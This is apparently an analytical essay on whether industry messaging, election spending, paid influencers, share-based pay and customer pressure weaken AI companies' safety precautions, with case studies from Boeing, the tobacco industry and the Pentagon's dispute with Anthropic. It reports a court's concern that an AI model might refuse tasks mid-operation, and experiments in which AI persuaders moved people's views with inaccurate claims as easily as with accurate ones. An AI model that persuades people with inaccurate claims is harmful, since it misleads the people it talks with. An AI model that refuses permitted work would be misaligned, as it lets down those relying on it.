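Promises of safety have probably made some other companies more careful, because they were afraid of being caught in a lie. These companies are hard to find because an avoided accident does not lead to a public inquiry. To estimate how often a company's message weakens its precautions, researchers would have to choose companies before knowing how they fared, record what each had promised, and compare their later decisions about precautions. Most of the internal documents researchers would need are confidential.

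### What follows for AI companies

The three cases show that a company's own message can weaken its precautions even when it has many capable engineers, and they show some of the ways this can happen. The Boeing case is the easiest to apply to AI. Suppose an AI company tells a bank that it can replace one model with the next without a new security review, and agrees to a discount if a review turns out to be necessary. If the new model can do something the old one could not, the company's staff have a reason to describe the new capability as an improvement to an existing feature. The bank's security team may then never learn that there is a new capability to test, even if nobody lies about a test result.

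TEPCO's difficulty is less likely to arise at AI companies. Several of them say that their technology could be very dangerous, so adding a protection does not contradict what they have told the public. They also update their products every few months, and customers expect each version to fix faults in the last one. The risk is greater when a company has made a specific and absolute claim, such as that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon. A researcher who finds an exception then has to challenge the company's public position as well as report a fault.

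An AI company, like OceanGate, may have a leader who decides both when to launch and whether people who object keep their jobs. Employees there can infer from the leader's public statements about caution what may happen if they ask for a delay. The largest AI companies have boards, big customers and many competing experts, so the leader's views should matter less than they did at OceanGate, but they may matter just as much in a small team that reports directly to the chief executive.

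An outside campaign has none of the means that made these messages effective, such as the power to dismiss an engineer or take $1 million off the price of an aircraft. It would have to work through those who can impose similar penalties, such as customers, investors and governments, or persuade the company to adopt the message as its own.

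## Influence campaigns and how they differ from open argument

Premise 5 is that organised campaigns spread the framing of precautions as obstacles to progress, and that this framing reaches the people who make decisions. The first part is easier to check, because anyone who buys political advertising in the United States leaves at least some records. Before the congressional elections of November 2026, two networks of political groups spent more than $100 million on opposite sides of the dispute over AI regulation. Much of the money came from AI companies, their executives and their investors. Many of the networks' advertisements did not mention AI.

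### What counts as an influence campaign

An influence campaign is a coordinated effort to change what a chosen target believes or does. This definition includes efforts that argue openly, such as a charity's drive to get people to wear seat belts. A campaign differs from open argument when its organisers hide who is behind it or don't care whether their claims are true.

Hiding the source of a claim matters because readers use it to decide how much to trust the claim. If one group secretly pays ten influencers to post that safety rules will help China win, a reader may think ten people came to that view independently. Indifference to truth matters because it makes argument pointless. Someone who sincerely thinks a safety test is useless may change their mind on learning that the test caught a problem, but an organiser who chose the claim because it polls well has no reason to drop it.

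By this standard, a chief executive who complains about regulation in an interview is arguing openly, not running an influence campaign. He may be wrong and have billions at stake, but listeners know who he is and can take his interests into account. An advocacy group also argues openly if it publishes its reasons and its funders. American lobbyists meet officials in private, but federal law requires them to register and name their clients. Advertisements are one-sided, but if they are labelled, viewers know that someone paid for them.

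Indifference to truth is hard to establish because it depends on what the organisers privately believe. The best evidence is a private document that contradicts the public message. Telling different audiences opposite things is weaker evidence.

An attack on the New York politician Alex Bores is a borderline case. Bores co-wrote his state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and ran for Congress in 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, a group with money from AI investors attacked him over his earlier job at Palantir, a data company that works for the US immigration agency. Bores called the claims false and said he had left Palantir because of its work for the agency. He also pointed out that one of the group's donors was a Palantir co-founder who supports the immigration crackdown.

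The donors' names were in public filings, and Bores acknowledged that the group had been open about opposing him because of AI. But a voter who saw only an advertisement about immigration would not have known that AI was the reason. The attack therefore counts as an influence campaign with a partly hidden purpose. It is very unlikely to have spread the idea that AI precautions are obstacles to progress, because an advertisement about immigration gives viewers no reason to think differently about those precautions.

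A campaign can also spread a true claim, so finding out who paid for a message is a reason to check it but does not prove it false.

### How tobacco companies sold doubt

In January 1954, weeks after newspapers reported that cigarette tar had caused tumours in mice, American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. The statement called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", which is close to how the nuclear industry later defined safety culture. The companies also announced a committee to fund research. Some of this work was good science, but much of it had little to do with whether smoking caused cancer.

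A 1969 memo from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson stated that "doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind. Cigarette companies only had to make the danger of smoking seem uncertain, not show that cigarettes were safe, so they called for more research, paid scientists to look for other causes of disease and urged journalists to report both sides. Health officials then had to prove the danger beyond any remaining doubt, as Thiokol's engineers had to before Challenger's launch.

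Internal papers show that some tobacco executives knew their companies' public claims were false. In 1963 Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote privately that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug. Lawsuits in the 1990s made millions of pages of internal documents public. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the major companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. The tobacco campaign therefore met every part of the definition, including indifference to truth, which is usually hard to prove.

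The 1969 memo was about persuading the general public, but in their best-known dealings with their own scientists, the tobacco companies relied more on authority than on persuasion. In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, researchers at Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine. The company stopped them from publishing and closed their laboratory in 1984. Like the Boeing employees who discussed the name of MCAS, DeNoble and Mele already had the facts, and reading doubts in a newspaper would not have changed what they knew. The campaign may have reassured employees who had never seen such results, but these documents don't show whether it did.

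By 1969 the evidence against cigarettes was overwhelming, and the US Surgeon General had concluded five years earlier that smoking caused lung cancer in men. By contrast, specialists still disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, so a person who asks for more evidence may be sincere. The tobacco papers show that an industry can deliberately create doubt, but they are not evidence that AI companies or investors have done so.

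### The two election networks

Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws on AI. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it works independently of the candidates. According to Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, election filings show that Leading the Future's network received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders.

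Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic pledged $20 million to the network's non-profit arm, Public First Action, in February 2026, and Koltai puts its total at $40 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the following figures for the two networks.

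| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

AI super PACs have spent $79 million on House and Senate races alone, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

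Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of influence, because it mostly supported candidates who were likely to win anyway. Sledge (*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026) calculated shortly before the vote that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In one such race, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost, even though Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024 (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

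Bores's primary loss in June was Leading the Future's most prominent success, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In Florida the network spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship, but he endorsed state AI rules that the network's funders oppose.

Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". His network's money may have had little effect on them. Democrats won across the country and many voters were angry about data centres, while most of the Republicans either network supported in close races lost. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, so Leading the Future failed if it was trying to make the public more relaxed about AI.

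Koltai analysed more than 300 online video advertising campaigns and found that the Leading the Future and Public First networks both often left out AI. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Groups funded by Public First also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. This is some evidence that neither network cared much about what its advertisements claimed about Trump, but it doesn't show that either was insincere about AI.

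Leading the Future borrowed this approach from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent $133 million with its affiliates on congressional races in 2024. Part of the aim was to frighten legislators. Doug Calidas, of a group that favours tougher AI rules, told Bloomberg, in the article that the Los Angeles Times carried, that politicians in both parties feared a repeat. The threat works without persuading legislators that safety rules are an obstacle to progress, because they may vote against an AI bill only for fear of losing the next primary. It could still work if Leading the Future did badly in an election, because blocking a law in Congress takes fewer votes than passing one.

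Both networks also keep some of their finances out of public view. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises The Intercept's finding that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules, and Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept.

Sledge reports that Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending the company's money on elections. Public First Action gave about $24 million to three super PACs, but it does not have to name its donors or list its payments, so outsiders cannot check whose money that was. Even if it kept to the condition, a large gift for its non-election work would let it spend more of its other money on elections.

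### Paid influencers and the accounts that mocked "doomers"

Build American AI, a non-profit tied to Leading the Future, came much closer to spreading the idea that precautions are obstacles to progress. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. Lorenz received one of the offers, according to *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, an article critical of OpenAI in the newsletter Obsolete.

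The Insider's summary of the WIRED report describes two rounds of posts. In the first, lifestyle influencers praised American innovation. At least one of these posts had an advertising label that did not name the sponsor, and it was later edited to mention a partnership with Build American AI. The second round had a suggested script in which the speaker warned that China might get her data, her children's data and American jobs if it overtook the United States in AI. An employee of one agency said the aim was to shift the debate subtly.

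The offers, the employee's account and the added line leave little doubt that Build American AI paid for posts and that some viewers could not tell that they were paid for. OpenAI and Palantir denied funding the group. OpenAI also said in June that "no outside political group" spoke for it and that Brockman's support for Leading the Future was personal. But Obsolete cites WIRED's reporting that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped set up Leading the Future. Lehane says he is not involved in its daily work or decisions.

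Build American AI also claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found from Google and Meta data that advertisements to collect sign-ups had cost between $500,000 and $600,000 by early March 2026, or about a dollar a name. The people on the list appear to be real, but they may not have known what they were joining. One advertisement said Congress "must act now", while the group's template letter asked legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations". Neither Build American AI nor Leading the Future addressed Transformer's questions.

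The evidence about fake accounts is less conclusive. Lorenz and Johnston's *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets* linked the super PAC to "Doomers are dumb", an X account that appeared ten days after Build American AI filed its founding papers. In October 2025, around the time Build American AI began campaigning publicly, the account switched from general jokes to posts about AI. It began to argue with "Jonathan Doomer", an account that posed as a frightened critic of AI and had started posting about AI on the same day.

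According to Obsolete, the supposed critic responded to a warning about AI by posting a picture of an assault rifle. If the same people ran both accounts, they invented a violent opponent who would make real critics look dangerous, which would be strong evidence that they were indifferent to truth. But the matching dates are only circumstantial evidence, and neither account's posts prove who paid for them. Separately, Johnston reported that a contractor for Build American AI was using AI-generated "journalists" to smear critics. Leading the Future replied that a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the contract.

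Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* describes a larger operation, in which more than 80 influencers on X had "likely" received money to promote articles about AI. It identified them by tracing the web addresses through which links passed. These addresses are good evidence that the posts were coordinated, but the client behind most of the posts is unknown. It attributes at least two dozen AI campaigns to Urban Legend, a marketing company that declined to comment. One post was labelled as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. Some of the promoted articles attacked "AI doomers", but three took a cautious view of AI.

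Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, the industry watchdog that publishes Model Republic, collected more than 10,000 posts from September 2026 for *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026). Attacks on people who warn about AI had risen sharply after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic warning that AI could kill everyone. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz or industry groups, although some had no known connection to the industry.

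The timing does not establish coordination, because people who sincerely disagreed with Coxon would also have posted in the days after his warning, when millions of others were discussing it. Johnston also chose accounts that were spreading the attacks, so the sample cannot be used to estimate what share of all critics had industry ties. Payments or shared instructions would be much better evidence of coordination.

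Most of this material presents laws, or the people who want them, as the obstacle, and very little of it concerns precautions that companies choose for themselves. The nearest exception in Johnston's collection is a series of attacks on METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. An AI company that lets METR examine a model is taking a precaution, and staff who come to see METR as a political opponent might be less willing to give it access. The material therefore supports the first half of premise 5 well for campaigns against regulation, but only weakly for campaigns against testing.

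### The charge that safety warnings are the real campaign

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies influence the rules, or the officials who enforce them, to their own advantage. Trump went further in September 2026 and described a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* argued the same month that Amodei wanted an "AI cartel", in which high compliance costs would keep small competitors out of a market that Anthropic and OpenAI already dominated.

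The charge combines two claims, that the warnings are insincere and that the resulting rules would benefit large companies. There is considerable evidence against the first claim. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill all humans, and put the chance above 10% within a decade (quoted in RedState's *Trump*, 2026). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. A company that only wanted favourable rules would be unlikely to want its staff to admit that in public.

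But sincere people can help a company profit. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this in 1983 with American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained from them because their legal competitors had to close. Anthropic's researchers could fully believe their warnings while its shareholders benefit from a rule that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

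Whether a safety rule favours large AI companies over start-ups depends on its terms. Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic had supported a California law, SB 53, whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That law costs Anthropic money and spares most start-ups, which is the opposite of what Sacks described. A costly licence for every developer would fit his description much better. Critics can therefore test the charge against each proposal without guessing at anyone's motives.

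Safety groups also run campaigns. Public First Action chooses its targets and coordinates its message, and in July 2026 announced a $15 million project to win over Republicans and conservatives, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*. Transformer criticises it for presenting its work as a fight against "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was a technology company worth $380 billion. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to reach the public with their message about AI risk. Public First Action therefore meets the definition of an influence campaign, including some concealment of its funding.

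The allegations of fake accounts and smears are against the groups that oppose regulation. But much of the reporting behind them comes from Johnston and the watchdog he works for, which may have investigated safety groups less closely. A fair comparison would require tracing both sides' payments with the same methods.

### Whom the campaigns tried to reach

Leading the Future and Public First addressed voters in the districts where they spent money, and used the results to influence legislators. Build American AI aimed its paid posts at ordinary social media users and its list of supporters at Congress. Urban Legend's influencers mostly reached conservatives, and Public First Action's July project had a similar audience. None of the reporting describes a campaign designed for the staff of AI companies. Any effect on how those staff judge a precaution would be indirect, for example through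 laws that Congress passes or blocks, or through posts they happen to read.

The clearest contact between these campaigns and company staff is a dispute at OpenAI, in which the staff influenced the campaign. Employees objected to Brockman's support for Leading the Future, especially after the attack on Bores. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the dispute using internal messages. Brockman had given the group $25 million and had planned to give another $25 million. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told staff he no longer intended to, because it had become "so much of a distraction".

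The employees were objecting to a political donation that embarrassed their company. They might respond differently to a colleague who argues that a particular test is slowing them down, especially if they are behind schedule.

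## How an outside message can reach decisions inside an AI company

Brockman's colleagues at OpenAI objected to a campaign and got him to withdraw a donation, so AI staff don't automatically accept what campaigners tell them. But a message can affect a company's decisions even if most employees reject it. A chief executive might repeat it, or it might change who wants to work there. Investors and customers might make delays more expensive. Employees who disagree with the message might keep quiet because they think, perhaps wrongly, that their colleagues agree with it. In the best-documented case, a government customer relied more on penalties than on persuasion.

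### Leaders who repeat the message

An engineer can ignore a stranger on social media who calls safety testing a waste of time. If her chief executive says the same thing, she has more reason to keep any disagreement to herself, as employees at OceanGate had.

*AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, a 2024 opinion essay from Interconnects, argues that a company's employees mirror their leaders, even if they do not realise it. The essay offers no measurements. It says AI laboratories were becoming less cautious because they needed so much capital that they had to look like normal companies to investors. A leader under that pressure may start calling tests an obstacle without having heard of any campaign.

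It is also hard to tell who influenced whom. Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, so his views on regulation can't be evidence that the group persuaded him. To show that a campaign changed a leader's mind, an investigator would need evidence of the leader's views before and after it, such as a board paper that adopts the campaign's argument. Similar wording isn't enough, because executives and campaigners often have the same interests and read the same commentators.

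A leader's remarks should matter less if somebody else decides whether the tests are complete, and if staff can challenge the leader without risking their jobs.

### Hiring and departures

A company's priorities can shift without anyone changing their mind if cautious people leave and less cautious people replace them. A company with a reputation for treating tests as delays may deter cautious applicants and attract people who want to move fast. In a company that grows quickly, hiring can matter much more than resignations, though resignations get more attention.

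An invented company has 1,000 employees, 30% of whom are cautious, meaning that they would support delaying a launch over an ambiguous test result. Each year 20% of the cautious employees leave, twice the rate of the others, and the company then hires enough people to double in size. In the first year it loses 60 cautious employees and 70 others, so 870 remain and it hires 1,130. If 30% of the new hires are cautious, the 339 of them join the 240 cautious employees who stayed, for a total of 579 out of 2,000, or 29%.

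The table compares this with what happens if only 10% of new hires are cautious. All the figures are illustrative.

| Assumptions | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious staff leave at 20%, others at 10%; 30% of hires are cautious | 30% | 29% | 29% | 28% |
| Everyone leaves at 10%; 10% of hires are cautious | 30% | 19% | 14% | 12% |
| Cautious staff leave at 20%, others at 10%; 10% of hires are cautious | 30% | 18% | 13% | 11% |

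The higher departure rate makes little difference because so many people join each year. If the company stayed at 1,000 people and hired only to replace those who left, and 30% of hires were cautious, the cautious share would fall further, to about 25% after three years.

The example treats employees as interchangeable. If the people who leave ran the tests or attended the launch meetings, the percentages understate the loss. Because the company is growing rapidly, more than half the staff are also new after a year, and they will learn from their colleagues what is normal there.

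Resignations over safety are weak evidence that outside messages have changed who works at a company, because staff may be objecting to priorities the company set without outside influence. Cautious employees who leave may also strengthen a competitor, as happened when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. A company could learn more by asking people who turn down its job offers why, and comparing the answers from year to year.

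### Pay in shares

AI companies pay many employees partly in shares that typically vest over several years, so employees who leave early lose the shares that haven't vested. Suppose an engineer has $2 million in unvested shares. A delay that reduces the company's value by 1% would cost her $20,000, but if she loses her job for insisting on the delay, she could lose all $2 million.

An outside message mainly affects the smaller of these amounts, by convincing investors that a delay is a bad sign. If Anthropic goes public, as it plans, its staff will be able to see within minutes how investors react to a delay. The fear of dismissal depends on how managers treat people who object, whatever investors think about testing.

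Research on accounting fraud offers some evidence that this kind of pay discourages people from speaking up. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, studied US companies that had misreported their finances. These companies granted ordinary employees more stock options during the years of misreporting than in other years, and those that granted more were less likely to face whistleblower allegations. This fits the idea that options discourage employees from reporting wrongdoing, but other differences between the companies could explain it. The finding also may not apply to a shortened test, which is less clearly wrong than accounting fraud.

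Owning shares can also make staff more careful, since a serious accident could make the shares worthless. That incentive is strongest for employees who can't sell for years, and for failures that customers would notice. It gives employees little reason to guard against a danger that would probably appear only after they had sold.

### Large customers and governments

A customer that dislikes a precaution can demand its removal and take its business elsewhere if the company refuses. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, went much further in a dispute with Anthropic over restrictions on the department's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The dispute was not about how long Anthropic tests its models before release.

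The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that are largely undisputed. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible. The restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

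In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. The heading in his memo included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism", an example of a customer framing precautions as obstacles. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree and threatened otherwise to declare it a supply chain risk, a designation that can exclude a company from defence contracts. He also warned that the department might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

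Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with it.

The department relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. The court pointed out that the department had kept negotiating after the ban and told Anthropic "we are very close here", which was inconsistent with really fearing sabotage.

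On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other law, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The vote was two to one. The majority found it reasonable to worry that Claude might refuse a task during a military operation, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority thought this law did not require bad intent by Anthropic, but the dissenting judge thought it did. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which criticises the decision, reports that the majority also attributed the designation to the failed contract negotiations and not to Anthropic's public statements.

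Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). While the September ruling stands, contractors may have to stop using Claude in their work for the Department of War.

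The government has a reasonable argument about control. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. A commander can hardly plan an operation around software whose maker might object to its use. But the department could have solved that problem by changing suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

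The dispute is mixed evidence about whether customer pressure weakens precautions. Anthropic offered to give up most of its restrictions but kept the two it considered essential, even though, by its own account to the appeals court, it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A smaller company might have given in. Euronews (2026) describes a deal that OpenAI signed with the department that February as allowing "unfettered use" of its AI in military operations, but a journalist's brief description is weak evidence of what OpenAI conceded. In October, 17 former national security officials arguing for a rehearing told the appeals court that its ruling could discourage other developers from adopting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. It is too early to check their prediction.

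Hegseth could punish Anthropic for keeping the restrictions, so he did not have to persuade anyone there that they were a mistake. A campaign that won over a government could exploit that power, but these rulings do not settle whether any campaign influenced Hegseth. Courts can protect a company from such pressure, but so far the two courts have disagreed. A company that depends less on any one customer can also refuse more easily.

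### What staff think their colleagues believe

Employee silence means that staff keep a concern to themselves because raising it seems risky or useless. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees from several industries and found that 85% had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear that others would see them negatively, for example as troublemakers, and that this would damage relationships they valued. Some also expected that speaking up would change nothing. The sample was small, and the 85% includes people who had felt this way only once, so the study does not show how often people stay silent.

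The obstacle frame could make this fear worse by giving people a label for colleagues who urge caution. If people at a company joke about "doomers", an employee who asks for another test may worry that colleagues will call her one.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how a small change of this kind could silence a whole group. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), each person has a threshold, the number of others who have to act before that person will. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but the model also works for speaking up at a company. Suppose that 100 employees share a concern and their thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 speaks first, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to speak. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

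If the person with threshold 1 instead had threshold 2, the first person would still speak, but everyone else would be waiting for at least two people, so nobody would join in. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51. A survey of attitudes would show almost no difference between the two companies, although 100 people would speak up in the first and only one in the second.

In a company like this, attacks on "doomers" could have a large effect by making a single employee slightly more hesitant to speak up. But the example was designed to be sensitive to small changes. If ten employees would speak up whatever the others did, one hesitant colleague would not stop the rest. Employees also talk privately, so they can learn that others share their concern before anyone raises it in a meeting.

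Staff may overestimate or underestimate how much their colleagues worry about the risks of AI. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that suggested most were not concerned about an existential threat, despite the warnings of prominent people in the field. An employee who judged her colleagues by those warnings might overestimate their concern. However, Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, describes a report for the US government that found significant worries about safety among staff at leading AI companies. A podcast summary by Qureshi describes off-the-record interviews with researchers at leading laboratories who acknowledged the risks of AI but kept building it. Someone who saw only their work might underestimate their concern.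 An anonymous poll within the company would give staff a better idea of what their colleagues think.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a survey by the marketing firm Movchan Agency, in which 82% of the AI workers surveyed said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry, and 40% cited fear of losing shares or vesting.

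This is weak evidence about the companies that build the most capable models. "AI workers" could include people who add chatbots to shopping websites, and the question combined safety concerns with everyday doubts about accuracy. A marketing firm benefits from a striking result, and the percentage could be much too high if dissatisfied workers were more likely to answer. Even if the percentage is accurate, it is close to the 85% that Milliken and colleagues found in other industries two decades earlier, so it doesn't show that AI staff are unusually silent.

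### AI systems as persuaders

An AI system can hold a separate conversation with each person a campaign wants to reach. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on a British policy issue, chatted by text with an AI or a person without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

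| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The AI still led them by 4.1 points after they had practised against it and studied what it would have said in their place. The lead disappeared when the AI had to match their message length and writing speed. Its advantage seems to come largely from how many factual claims it can fit into a conversation. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

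In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. One conversation would therefore probably not change an employee's priorities for long, but the experiments did not test whether repeated conversations have a more lasting effect. The participants were also survey volunteers who typically chatted for 14 minutes, and engineers with deadlines may not give a campaign that much time. AI systems that employees use at work might also influence how they think about precautions.

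### Whether technical staff would resist

People who build AI systems know a great deal about them and may see through a slogan about delays, but professional expertise doesn't guarantee resistance, as the framing experiment with intelligence agents suggested. Hackenburg and colleagues provide some evidence that knowledge helps. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. But 5.4 points is still a substantial lead, and it doesn't measure the AI's total effect.

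Technical knowledge also covers only some of the relevant questions. An engineer may know exactly what a test can detect but know no more than anyone else about how close a Chinese competitor is, or whether customers will leave if a launch is two weeks late. Many campaign messages are about competitors, so her expertise may not help her judge them.

Outside pressure can also make people more resistant to it, as it did with voters in the Swiss referendum, who fell back on their party loyalties. During Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor, according to court records at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Those employees were self-selected, and their brief is weak evidence of how their colleagues would react to a complaint about the test schedule.

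Staff who become resistant to messages attacking precautions might protect useful ones, but they might also stop listening to good criticism. If a researcher assumes that anyone who calls a test useless is repeating an industry slogan, she may keep running a test that has never detected any of the faults planted to check whether it works.

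## What has happened inside AI companies so far

Since 2024, several AI companies have weakened published safety commitments, and senior safety staff have left OpenAI and Anthropic with complaints about priorities or culture. But OpenAI has also twice stopped training its most capable models after safety incidents, and it is not clear that leaders and staff at these companies now give safety less weight.

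Competition, rapid growth, new information and outside messages could each explain why a company weakened a precaution, and each should leave different evidence. If the company learned something that made an old rule look too strict, it should be able to name what it learned. A new exception that depends on what rivals do suggests competition. Rapid growth should show up as a change in who works at the company. For an outside campaign to be the cause, its message must have come before the decision, and someone involved in the decision must have taken it seriously.

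### Resignations and trial and error at OpenAI

In 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, and promised 20% of its computing power for safety research. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and criticized the company's priorities (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI dissolved the team within a year of creating it, and Fortune later reported that the team had never received the promised computing power.

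Altman replied, agreeing with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The missing computing power is better evidence than Leike's complaint, because OpenAI had promised a specific share. A chip that runs safety experiments can't train or run a product at the same time, so production pressure is the obvious explanation for the shortfall.

The same month, Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees had to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company, or else lose shares they had already earned. This gave staff a strong reason to keep quiet, but the practice went back to at least 2019, so it is not a sign of recent decline. OpenAI dropped it after Vox's report.

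OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI commits to first confirming that the danger has changed, announcing the adjustment, and keeping its own safeguards at a more protective level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) found comparable provisions at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It warns that if companies measure themselves against each other, one company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for the rest. The argument for such provisions is that withholding a capability may protect nobody if anyone can get it elsewhere.

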